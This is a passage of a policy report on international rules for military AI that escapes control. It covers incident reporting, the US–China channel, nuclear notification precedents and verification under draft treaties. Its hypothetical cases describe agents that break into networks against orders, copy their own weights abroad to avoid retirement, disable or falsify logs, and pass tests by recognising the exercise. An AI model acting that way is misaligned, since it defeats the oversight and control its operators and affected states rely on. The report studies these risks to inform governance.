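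REAIM also calls for audit trails and incident reporting. An audit trail could have alerted the duty officer before the company complained, if the agent could not edit it. But the text does not specify who should receive the reports, so the unit could comply without informing the neutral country.

Some governments stressed "measures to securely disable systems at the point of retirement", which is the most relevant wording for the logistics agent. They were probably thinking of old equipment that someone might steal or reactivate, but the ministry's agent escapes because the ministry plans to retire it. To apply the wording to this case, the ministry would cut the agent's outside connections before scheduling its replacement, and check afterwards that no copy of the weights had left. REAIM's advice to protect the confidentiality of data supports similar precautions, although its examples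 of the threat are manipulation and terrorists rather than the system itself.

Once a copy of the AI system is on a server abroad, the UN General Assembly has one advantage over a group of 35 states, because almost any country where the server might be is a member. That would matter if the members had agreed to help one another find and shut down such copies, but so far they have agreed only to hold talks.

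The case of the two obedient advisers fits these talks best, because nearly every document in both processes mentions escalation and none limits the concern to faulty systems. The secretary-general's summary attributes the danger to the speed and scale of AI-supported operations as well as to technical failure. REAIM recommends that states consider "crisis-communication arrangements", which in this case might mean a telephone line on which one side could explain that its fuel trucks were part of an exercise.

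A crisis hotline would have to be fast. Suppose a crisis lasts ninety minutes and each proposal and approval takes ten, so the two sides take nine steps in total. If arranging a call between capitals takes half an hour, three steps will have happened before anyone speaks, and more will follow while the leaders talk. A permanent line between duty officers, with an agreement that neither side will raise its alert further during a call, would be more useful than a line between presidents, who may be asleep.

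REAIM also encourages joint tabletop exercises. Two rivals could use one to study how their AI advisers might react to each other without revealing the real systems, for example by giving both sides a commercial model and a published set of instructions. The result would be approximate but useful. However, the A Coruña text makes all such measures voluntary, and neither the United States nor China signed it. France and Ukraine did sign, but they would rarely need a hotline with each other.

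## Who is told, and who can check, when a military system goes wrong

A crisis line helps only if someone at one end knows that a system has gone wrong and is free to say so. In the first test case, the neutral country's telephone company noticed the intrusion before the unit that had launched the agent did. A real civilian case from 2026 followed a similar course, but far more slowly.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

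On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a government data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI knew. Another 10 to 40 passed before the government knew, depending on the date in August. A rule requiring the company to report within five days of discovery would therefore have saved 5 to 35 days. Most of the delay occurred before OpenAI noticed, and no reporting deadline can shorten that part.

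Data-breach laws generally don't fit well when a developer's AI system enters another organisation's system. They require the organisation whose system was entered (in Australian privacy law, the organisation that holds the data) to report the breach, on the reasonable assumption that intruders won't report themselves. But an AI developer may be willing to report the intrusion, and may be the only party that knows about it.

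Suppose the same agent had belonged to a foreign army's cyber unit. The officer who found the entry in the logs would have told a commander and a lawyer, who would both have seen that notifying Canberra would reveal the agent's existence and some of its abilities. Australia might have learned of the intrusion only from its own records, if at all. It would then have had no good way to tell a stray agent from ordinary spying.

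If the agent had been civilian but the portal had belonged to the Australian armed forces, investigators would have looked for a foreign government behind the agent. A company's explanation in September that its software had entered the portal on its own might have been true but would have been hard to believe. If both the agent and the target had been military, one side would have been secretive and the other suspicious, and 84 days is a long time for that to continue.

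### Inside the armed force

The duty to detect failures is weakest for military systems. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU AI Act will require organisations that use these systems to monitor them and keep their logs, but its military exemption removes this duty for a defence ministry.

The best-known national rule is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The 2023 version requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. Developers must design a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, to stop or get further input from an operator. That would be a decent rule for an armed drone that might exceed its orders. However, the directive covers only weapon systems and expressly excludes cyber capabilities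 and unarmed platforms, so it applies to none of the systems in the three test cases. It also mainly governs what happens before a weapon enters service.

Once somebody has noticed a problem, the next step is an internal report. Under paragraph V.5 of the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents with autonomous weapons that may involve violations of IHL. "Must" is stronger than the "should" in the draft's paragraphs on testing and deactivation. But a country like the United States can easily accept the duty, because a Pentagon directive on the law of war already requires personnel to report possible violations up the chain of command.

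The clause is limited to IHL. If an armed autonomous drone strayed into a neighbour's airspace in peacetime and flew home without firing, it would violate the neighbour's sovereignty, but there would be no IHL violation to investigate. Under the preceding paragraph, V.4, states are to prevent and suppress violations of "international law, including IHL", so the drafters knew the broader phrase and did not use it for incidents. Because the mechanisms are internal, a state could also comply fully without telling the neighbour anything.

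### What the supplier learns

The company that trained the model is often best placed to explain its behaviour, but an armed force usually has no legal duty to tell the company when something goes wrong. The standard clause in American defence contracts instead requires the contractor to report any cyber incident affecting defence information to the Pentagon within 72 hours. The EU AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to tell the supplier about serious incidents, but not if the user is a defence ministry.

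The EU's AI Act leaves unclear whether a company that learns of a military incident must report it to the EU. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty applies to models, which the act's military exemption doesn't mention. But the act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and a system on a military network is exempt.

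Some incidents may fall below the act's threshold, in which case that argument would not arise. For critical infrastructure, the act requires a disruption that is "serious and irreversible". Two towns losing telephone service for a day might not qualify, even if the agent belonged to a civilian operator such as a bank. The EU's voluntary code of practice is better suited to the logistics agent, because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's exfiltration of its own weights. But the five days begin only when the company becomes aware of the breach, and in the test case the weights leave from the ministry's network, so the company may not know.

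California, where several of the largest developers are based, requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Part of the reporting duty depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes lawful federal government activity. Developers therefore probably wouldn't have to report some Pentagon incidents, though they might still have to report a model that injured someone after its operators lost control of it.

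Contracts could fill the gap, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 shows how far they are from doing so. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk when the company refused. Anthropic sued, and the government argued, among other things, that the company might disable or alter its model during a military operation. In a court declaration that March, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who led Anthropic's public-sector business, replied that it could not. Once the model ran on the government's classified systems, he wrote, the company couldn't change it without the government's approval and couldn't see what users entered.

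If that is right, Anthropic could neither notice a misbehaving military agent by itself nor correct one. The Pentagon was reasonable to worry about a contractor being able to shut off its systems. But it could let a few engineers with security clearances read an agent's logs without giving them any control over the agent. OpenAI says its agreement with the Pentagon keeps its models in the cloud and involves cleared OpenAI staff, which would allow something like this. Secrecy law would still stop those staff from telling a foreign government, or most of their own colleagues, what they saw.

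A more basic limitation of terms of use is that they regulate only misuse, through the customer's promises about what its people will do with the model. If an agent breaks into a telephone company against orders, the customer has not broken those promises, so the supplier has nothing to enforce. A contract for military agents would need a separate clause requiring the customer to report unintended behaviour, with a deadline, a named contact and an agreed way to remove operational details.

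### Telling the other country

No treaty specifically requires a state to notify another when its military AI goes wrong. The closest general rule comes from a 1949 case in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the damage caused when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. It also held that a state may not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate the rights of other states.

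A lawyer for the neutral country could argue that a state which knows its agent is loose in a telephone network has a similar duty to warn. This argument is fair but untested, and the court was dealing with explosives that could kill sailors. The second half of the ruling may be more useful for the logistics agent. Once the ministry had warned the country whose server holds the copy, that country could not plead ignorance if the copy attacked someone.

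### The US–China incident channel

The first agreement between rival powers on AI incidents came out of trade diplomacy. In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks about AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* ("The US and China set up a hotline") reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a channel for AI incidents to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September, amid worries about cyberattacks, biological misuse and failures of autonomous systems. The White House announced the channel on 25 September.

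*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same. The American text provides for a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents" instead. Neither text defines an incident or mentions armed forces. VietNamNet reports that neither government had explained how the channel would work or which agency would use it.

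On 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents and said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days later, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that his remarks did not establish whether the channel was working. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

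It is unconfirmed whether the exchange due by November took place. China's commerce ministry said the United States and China had held a first session in September. In mid-November the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that they had scheduled the next one for 27 November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was not the working session their governments had promised.

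Analysts have proposed different thresholds for an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These thresholds give different results in the test cases. If the telephone company were Chinese and the agent American, Triolo's threshold would be met as soon as the agent broke in, while Chan's might not be met even after the telephones failed. A copied logistics agent on a Chinese server would probably meet Triolo's threshold but would not meet Chan's, since it harms nobody. Neither threshold covers the case of two advisory systems that work as intended.

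A lower threshold seems better for military systems, where the worst damage may come from what the other side thinks is happening. But it would produce more alerts, and officials who receive one every few days may stop reading them closely. One solution would be to grade the alerts, sending those about an intrusion into a shop's website to technical staff and those about anything near a military network to more senior officials. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders.

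Triolo thinks both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, because officials can't pass on what they haven't been told. For military agents, the armed forces would need a similar duty to inform whoever runs the channel. That may be awkward, because Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* places the dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade talks, led by Bessent and He. An American cyber unit that lost control of an agent in a Chinese port would have to tell the Treasury before the Treasury could notify China.

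The Chinese and US armed forces have their own channels. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes talks from 18 to 20 November on encounters at sea and in the air, and a meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Chinese account of these meetings doesn't mention AI. Officials on the military channels or the AI channel could therefore discuss a military AI agent, but neither group has said publicly that it is responsible for the subject. The simplest fix would be to put a defence official on each end of the AI channel.

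In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway, and a Russian radar crew took it for a possible missile attack. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the warning went to the wrong office and nobody passed it on to the crew.

The channel could also support the understanding on human involvement in military decisions that Bessent reported after Shenzhen. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. If one side suspected that a machine had acted alone, it could at least use the channel to ask the other side. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. The officials on both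 sides who will have to answer the calls could write some together with little effort.

### What nuclear accidents can teach

Governments have already written accident-notification rules for nuclear power, a field at least as secret as military AI. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the outside world learned of it two days later, after radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power station. By the end of September, states had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety, a state must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the accident's time, exact location and nature, and may supply further information in confidence. Each party must also name a contact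 point available around the clock.

The convention compromises on military sources. Its duty to notify covers accidents involving any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including those in submarines, but not accidents with nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" give notice of weapons accidents, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states declared that they would do so voluntarily.

An older agreement, made in 1971, goes further. It commits the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war, and of signs of interference with missile-warning systems or their communications. This is close to what a military AI channel would need, since the incidents are military by definition and are reported because they could be misunderstood. Had software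 agents existed in 1971, a cyber agent that disabled a logging tool in an early-warning network would plausibly have counted as interference.

| Rule | What triggers a notice | Who hears | Military sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–Soviet agreement, 1971 | A nuclear incident or interference with warning systems that could risk nuclear war | The other party | The main subject |
| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | A release that may cross a border and affect safety there | States that may be affected, and the international agency | Reactors covered; weapons voluntary |
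| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A serious incident | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Systems exempt; position of the model disputed |
| CCW draft, paragraph V.5 | A LAWS incident that may violate IHL | The state's own authorities | Covered |
| US–China channel, 2026 | "Incidents", undefined | The other government | Unstated |

The nuclear comparison has limits. Radioactive material reaches other countries' detectors whether or not a government admits an accident, so the government has little to gain by staying silent. A stray agent may leave traces only in the logs of the network it entered, and some agents have shown interest in falsifying logs. An agent can also cross a border in less than a second, so any country with a network could be affected.

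Militaries have sometimes withheld information about accidents even though radiation detectors are widespread. After an explosion during a weapons test near Nyonoksa in northern Russia in August 2019, the defence ministry said there had been no harmful release, although the nearby city of Severodvinsk had recorded a brief rise in radiation. The convention has probably helped more with civilian accidents than with military ones.

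### Is it better to keep quiet?

A government loses an advantage when it reports a stray military agent, because the other side learns that the agent exists and how it got in, and can close the route. The government also admits a possible breach of international law, and if the agent was spying, that mission is over. In the first test case, if the cyber unit warned the neutral country, that country might pass the news on to the hostile air-defence brigade.

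Silence is safest if the agent did no damage, is gone and will probably never be found. But the unit has to judge all of this within hours, using logs it may not be able to trust. If it is wrong, the other side discovers both the intrusion and the concealment, and will find an innocent explanation much harder to believe.

A notice that an intrusion was accidental may be false, because an attacker caught in a network has reason to claim the same. It is more credible if it arrives before the victim discovers the intrusion, because few attackers would reveal an undetected intrusion and lose their access. Suppose that one in five intrusions into a country's military networks is accidental and the rest are hostile, and that every state responsible for an accident sends a notice. If half of all attackers claim an accident once caught, a notice that arrives after discovery raises the probability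 of an accident only from 20% to 33%. If only 5% of attackers would send a notice before discovery, one that arrives then raises the probability to 83%.

The numbers are invented, but the advantage of speaking first doesn't depend much on them, and it is a strong reason to prepare the notice in advance. A short notice could give the network entered, the time, a statement that nobody authorised the intrusion, and instructions for removing the agent. It would reveal much less than the full log, and the recipient could check at least part of it. When the intrusion is near nuclear forces, the case for sending the notice is overwhelming, because losing an intelligence source is far less harmful than a false belief that a first strike has begun.

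Notification would help least in the case of the two obedient AI advisers, because there is no accident to report. Each government would have to disclose that it raised its military readiness partly because of an AI adviser's interpretation of the other side's fuel trucks, and it may not realize that this matters until late in the crisis.

### Investigation and correction

Once notified, the affected country will want to know whether the explanation is true. No outside body has a general right to examine a military AI incident. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI voluntarily let in independent investigators but kept the power to redact. Armed forces have security-cleared inspectors and auditors who are somewhat independent of the unit involved, but they report to their own government.

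Military aviation offers a workable model for part of this. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally runs a safety investigation, which keeps witnesses' statements confidential so that they will talk frankly, and a separate legal investigation whose report it can publish. Militaries could divide AI investigations in a similar way, keeping the agent's orders and target list in the confidential report and publishing the technical cause. A rival might doubt the published report, but it could check specific claims against its own logs.

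Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after changes to an autonomous weapon, but when fixing a fault means retraining the underlying model, the company that made the model usually has to do it. The same model may also run in hospitals and power stations. If an army finds that the model disables logging tools when they slow it down, and patches only its own version, the fault remains in the versions civilian customers use.

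The United States has a procedure for a similar conflict of interest. When a government agency discovers an unknown flaw in commercial software, a board of officials from several departments decides whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for intelligence work. The White House published the rules for these decisions in 2017. The board could also review cases of dangerous model behaviour. The case for telling the maker would usually be stronger there, because a model that ignores its operator is of little use as a secret weapon.

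## Proposals to regulate dangerous models whoever uses them

Duties to look for and report faults in a model usually depend on who uses the model and for what purpose. Several draft treaties would instead apply the same duties to any sufficiently dangerous model, whether a defence ministry or a company uses it. Nobody would then have to decide whether a logistics agent counts as military when it plans deliveries of non-combat supplies such as blankets.

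### Choosing a trigger

A treaty of this kind needs a test for identifying dangerous models. The simplest test is the computing power used in training, which a developer can calculate in advance from the number of chips and the length of the run. A test of what a model can do, such as break into a defended network without help, would measure the danger more directly. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, and would prefer limits on capabilities if these were workable. Their draft treaty uses computing power instead. It adds a list of approved training techniques because a new technique could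 produce a much more capable model from the same number of operations.

Regulating models by the computing power used to train them is attractive because a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations applies equally to a weapons laboratory and a start-up. But computing power indicates how capable a model might be, not whether it will stay within its orders, so the threshold would miss a small model that disobeys while covering a large one that obeys.

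### How two existing treaties treat armed forces

Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear material and toxic chemicals, and they chose differently in each case. States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accept safeguards, under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for their nuclear material and check that none goes into weapons. The standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, applies safeguards to material in "all peaceful nuclear activities" (text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists). The treaty bans nuclear explosives but permits other military uses, such as submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 of the agreement therefore lets a state take material out of safeguards for a permitted military activity, as the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2023) explains.

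To take material out of safeguards for military use, a state must inform the agency, promise that the material will not go into explosives, and agree on when safeguards will stop and resume. It must also keep reporting how much material is outside safeguards. The agency does not approve the military activity and learns nothing classified about it.

An AI treaty on this pattern would allow inspection only until a defence ministry took the model for military use. Inspectors might examine the base model at the company. The ministry would then notify them that it was withdrawing a copy for cyber operations, and would promise not to use it for some forbidden purpose, such as launching nuclear weapons. Nobody would inspect the copy until it returned to civilian use. This is acceptable for submarine fuel because the main fear is that the state will secretly make a bomb, and the agency at least knows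 how much material has been withdrawn. With a misaligned model, the fear is what the model itself will do while nobody is inspecting it. Recording how many copies were withdrawn is also less useful when the ministry can duplicate the weights in minutes. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept only voluntary safeguards, so a treaty that copied the nuclear rules closely might exempt the United States and China, where most frontier models come from.

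The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exemption. It defines chemical weapons to include toxic chemicals "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", provided that the types and quantities fit those purposes, according to the treaty text on Lewik. An army, like a water company, may hold chlorine to purify water but not to gas people. Armed forces may also use toxic chemicals for military purposes that do not depend on poisoning anyone, such as rocket fuel.

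An AI treaty of this type would cover a defence ministry's model from the beginning. But a test of purpose depends on what people intend, and a misaligned model does things nobody intended. The cyber unit's purpose, mapping a hostile network, would probably be lawful, but the agent would still break into the telephone company.

Another part of the chemical convention suits AI better. It lists the most dangerous chemicals, including sarin and mustard gas, and bars any state from holding more than one tonne of them in total, whatever its reasons. A cap on training operations is closer to this limit than to the purpose test. The convention also covers ordinary industry. *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, by the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, notes that someone could repurpose an existing chemical plant to make the weapons. The same reasoning applies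 equally to AI companies.

### What the drafts say about the military

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains the plainest military clause. It would require states to ban the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10²⁴ operations, so an army that already had a larger model would have to give it up. States would also have to rehearse emergency plans for halting a dangerous training run or stopping the spread of a dangerous model. Miotti, who now heads the campaign group ControlAI, called for a treaty again in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

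The MIRI draft has no exemption for defence. Each state would agree not to train new models above 10²⁴ operations or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so, and this would bind its defence ministry as part of the state. The draft's examples of possible exceptions are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Armed forces would get a concession only on inspections, where sensitive sites might have more automated checks and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) highlights a separate provision that recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail.

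The contractor discussed under the EU AI Act used 10²³ operations to adapt a model for military cyber work, and probably had no duties for that model in Europe. Under the MIRI draft, reporting would begin at 10²² operations, and 10²³ would be the most that anyone could add to a model that already existed when the treaty took effect. The contractor would have to give an international technical body supervised access to its training code and data, including the military documents. Even an American firm would need written approval from a Chinese inspector as well as an American one, both physically present, to train such a model.

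By contrast, the draft would let owners keep running existing models on monitored chips, because its aim is to prevent superintelligence and the drafters did not think existing models could do much to bring that about. An army could therefore keep using today's frontier models, including the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

Plans for an international agency differ mainly in who would control it. An earlier draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Article III gives it a conference of all the parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat, the same three organs as the chemical weapons organisation. Its drafters admit in the introduction that they are "not well-versed in international law". The agency in the MIRI paper has no conference, and its executive council initially consists of the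 United States and China, each with a veto. Russia, Britain and France would be bound by decisions about their military data centres but would have no vote on them. Others have favoured an agency modelled on the IAEA, an idea that António Guterres, then UN secretary-general, supported in 2023. Its founders would have to decide whether to copy the military exemption in paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement.

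More than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. It is an appeal, not a treaty text, and asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for. Its organisers' examples include delegating nuclear launch authority to AI and using weapons that kill without meaningful human control, both military uses. They also suggest banning systems that can replicate themselves without authorisation, or that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control. These last two examples describe the logistics agent better than anything in the autonomous weapons talks, but they do not specify how to test for such a system.

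Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, propose limiting computing power for military AI alone, instead of a general cap. This would spare civilian innovation, and they suspect that computing power tracks danger more closely in military systems, a hypothesis they leave for others to test. A practical problem is that most of the computing power goes into a model before any armed force obtains it. In the contractor's case, the military share of the operations is less than 0.2%. A ministry could therefore comply with a strict military limit by letting a company do most of the computation.

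| Proposal | What brings a model under the rules | Military use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti, 2023 | More than 10²⁴ training operations, or human-level ability | Banned in the same words as civilian use |
| Red lines call, 2025 | Particular uses and behaviours, for governments to agree | Examples include nuclear launch authority and autonomous weapons |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | New training above 10²⁴; further training of existing models above 10²³; reports from 10²² | No exemption; lighter inspection of sensitive sites |
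| Fujimoto and Benz, 2026 | Computing power for military AI | The only use covered |

### Checking a secret site

Inspectors could start by counting chips. Under the MIRI draft, every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be at a declared site within 120 days, and states would update their registers every 90 days. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines for producing them, so inspectors could learn much of what a ministry had bought from sales records, even for a classified programme. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a hidden site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

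Inspectors can check a base's declared chip count against its electricity use without entering the building. Suppose an air base declares 1,000 AI chips that each draw 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, for a total of 1.5 megawatts. If the base draws 15 megawatts, the other 13.5 could be powering radars and workshops, or 9,000 undeclared chips. On the MIRI paper's assumptions, 16 chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so 9,000 would need about 31 hours. An inspector who came once a month could miss the whole run. Even the 1,000 declared chips could do it in twelve days, so inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing.

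One way to tell whether a site can train large models or only use them is to inspect the cables between its chips. With current methods, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when answering questions, so a site with only slow connections between its chips can use a model but would struggle to train a large one. Inspectors can check the cables without seeing the data they carry, which makes this method attractive for military sites. It would work less well for training methods in which the model spends most of its time producing answers and only occasionally updates its weights.

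Another method is for the site to log everything its chips do and for inspectors to rerun a random sample of that work to see whether the results match. If 1% of the log were false, rerunning 300 pieces would expose at least one false entry about 95% of the time. At a secret site, the rerun would have to take place on a machine inside the building that displayed only "match" or "no match". Both governments would have to trust that machine, and Fujimoto and Benz describe building a computer that all sides trust as an unprecedented challenge.

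Arms control treaties have long limited what inspectors can see. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories, weigh the vehicles that came out and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Under the "managed access" rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host country can protect secrets during a challenge inspection of a suspected site by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers. These measures work well enough when chemical inspectors visit a shipyard, but AI inspectors would need to examine the computers.

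Tests of a model's behaviour could in principle respect secrecy too. The ministry would keep the weights on its own machine. Inspectors would bring invented missions, such as mapping a network that has one forbidden route, and an automatic scorer would report only how often the model took that route. To stop the ministry from presenting a tamer model, inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, with that of the model in operational use. Companies already run similar tests, and fingerprints are routine in software, but no armed force is known to have combined them for a rival's inspectors. The test would still miss a model that recognised the exercise, and it would not examine the ministry's real tools and permissions.

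Under the MIRI draft, a technical body would use such tests to decide whether to change the computing thresholds, not to license a particular agent. The body could, however, pause a monitored training run if it saw worrying behaviour.

Cameras, seals and resident inspectors already work in other fields. The IAEA, for example, collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. Verification tools specific to AI are much less developed. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that can securely report on their own use even when a state covertly tries to defeat them. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. Until such chips exist, their plan depends on keeping people permanently on site or switching existing chips off. Fujimoto and Benz find no method for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions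 that lead to catastrophic escalation, so inspectors can measure the size of a military AI programme much better than they can check whether its models will obey.

### Would a great power sign?

The obvious objection is that neither Washington nor Beijing would accept any of this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) acknowledged, even in the conference version of their paper, that the political will did not yet exist. They propose building up in stages, beginning with joint declarations and moving on to secure communication channels and confidential annual reports on each side's most consequential AI systems. The incident channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 could count as a small part of that. Scher and colleagues also cite precedents such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the leading powers scrap dozens of large warships.

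The precedents show that great powers sometimes limit their own forces, but the draft MIRI treaty would be harder for them to accept. Warships are easy to count, and a navy that scraps some keeps the rest. A state that left the MIRI treaty would have to give a year's notice and then surrender or disable all its large chip clusters under supervision. An army that relied on AI for intelligence and supply could hardly agree to lose both if its government withdrew. The trend in arms control is also unfavorable, as New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

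To make the treaty more acceptable, the drafters weakened it for military sites. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the executive council, so the United States could veto an inspection of an American base, and China of a Chinese one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, blocking an inspection takes a three-quarters majority of the council. A veto would arouse suspicion, and each power would still have its satellites and spies. But the veto brings the draft closer to the IAEA's paragraph 14 than its lack of a defence exemption suggests.

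States may object on grounds of secrecy even if inspectors never read a classified file. Fujimoto and Benz note the argument that a state which reveals its military vulnerabilities may invite an attack. Counting chips and measuring cables reveals little about missions, which partly answers the objection, but disclosing locations is harder to defend. The MIRI draft would require governments to declare where their large clusters are, and would authorise other states to sabotage or bomb clusters that they credibly suspect of serious violations. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that concentrated chips would be easier to disable, but a general staff would probably see the declared locations as a list of targets.

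Thresholds also become outdated quickly. The MIRI paper uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. That is below the reporting level, and 16 chips could do it in about a week. To address this, the treaty would let the technical body's director lower the thresholds at once in an emergency, subject to the council's approval after 30 days, and would ban research into more efficient training. The ban might work on companies, whose researchers publish and change jobs, but it would be very hard to verify in a classified laboratory with a dozen staff.

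Small adapted models fall outside the proposed rules even without any progress in algorithms. An army could download an open model and spend 5 × 10²¹ operations training it to attack networks without having to report it. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall models whose weights are already public, but argue that the priority is to prevent large improvements to them. That is a reasonable answer if the danger is superintelligence, but a poor one for a cyber agent, which can be dangerous if it is merely good at its task and does not reliably stay within its limits.

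The most discouraging comparison is with the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no verification system after decades of negotiation. Fujimoto and Benz blame the mixture of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of most of the research. They expect military AI to be harder still because software is intangible. This seems too pessimistic about the largest models, because training them currently takes thousands of specialised chips, whereas producing a dangerous pathogen takes only a small laboratory. Counting chips would probably work for frontier training today, but less well each year that states wait.

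### The three cases

In the case of the cyber agent that breaks into the telephone company, the proposals would help mainly before deployment. A frontier model that the army fine-tuned heavily would need approval, and inspectors who saw it ignoring limits in training could have the training run paused. No existing rule gives an outside body that power over a military model. After deployment, monitors would be checking that the agent's chips were not training a new model, so they would have no reason to notice which networks it entered.

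This approach best suits the case of the logistics agent that copies itself abroad, because rules attached to the model would still apply to the copy. If the model was above the threshold, Miotti's draft would require the country where the copy was running to end "possession and use" of it, and that country should have an emergency plan for doing so. The MIRI draft would help to find the copy if it ran on a declared cluster, because its work would not match the log. But the copy could run on a cluster small enough to need no declaration. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, and 16 H100 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

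The proposals would barely affect two AI advisers that obey their governments but drive each other's alert levels up. Both governments could lawfully run them on existing models. A tighter cap on training compute would not obviously help, because modest models escalate too. The models that Rivera and colleagues tested in 2024 included Meta's Llama 2, which escalated in the simulations like the others. Its largest version took about 8 × 10²³ operations to train, by the usual rule of thumb, which is below the 10²⁴ limit in both drafts.

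Enforcement could make this case worse. If one side sabotaged a data centre that it suspected of forbidden training, the MIRI draft would oblige the other side not to treat a measured operation as a provocation. But the other side's adviser, instructed to flag signs of an attack, would see a military computer system fail during a crisis and might report it as an attack.

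## Proposals to give the task to a security forum or divide it

A treaty on dangerous models would need a new agency, and even its drafters doubt that the political will exists. An existing security forum could start sooner, but no government appears to have asked one to take responsibility for military AI that its operators cannot stop. Officials and scholars have proposed forums for related subjects, such as autonomous weapons, military AI in general and the testing of frontier models. Anyone who wants to assign loss of control itself to a forum has to develop a plan from those proposals.

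### What a home would need

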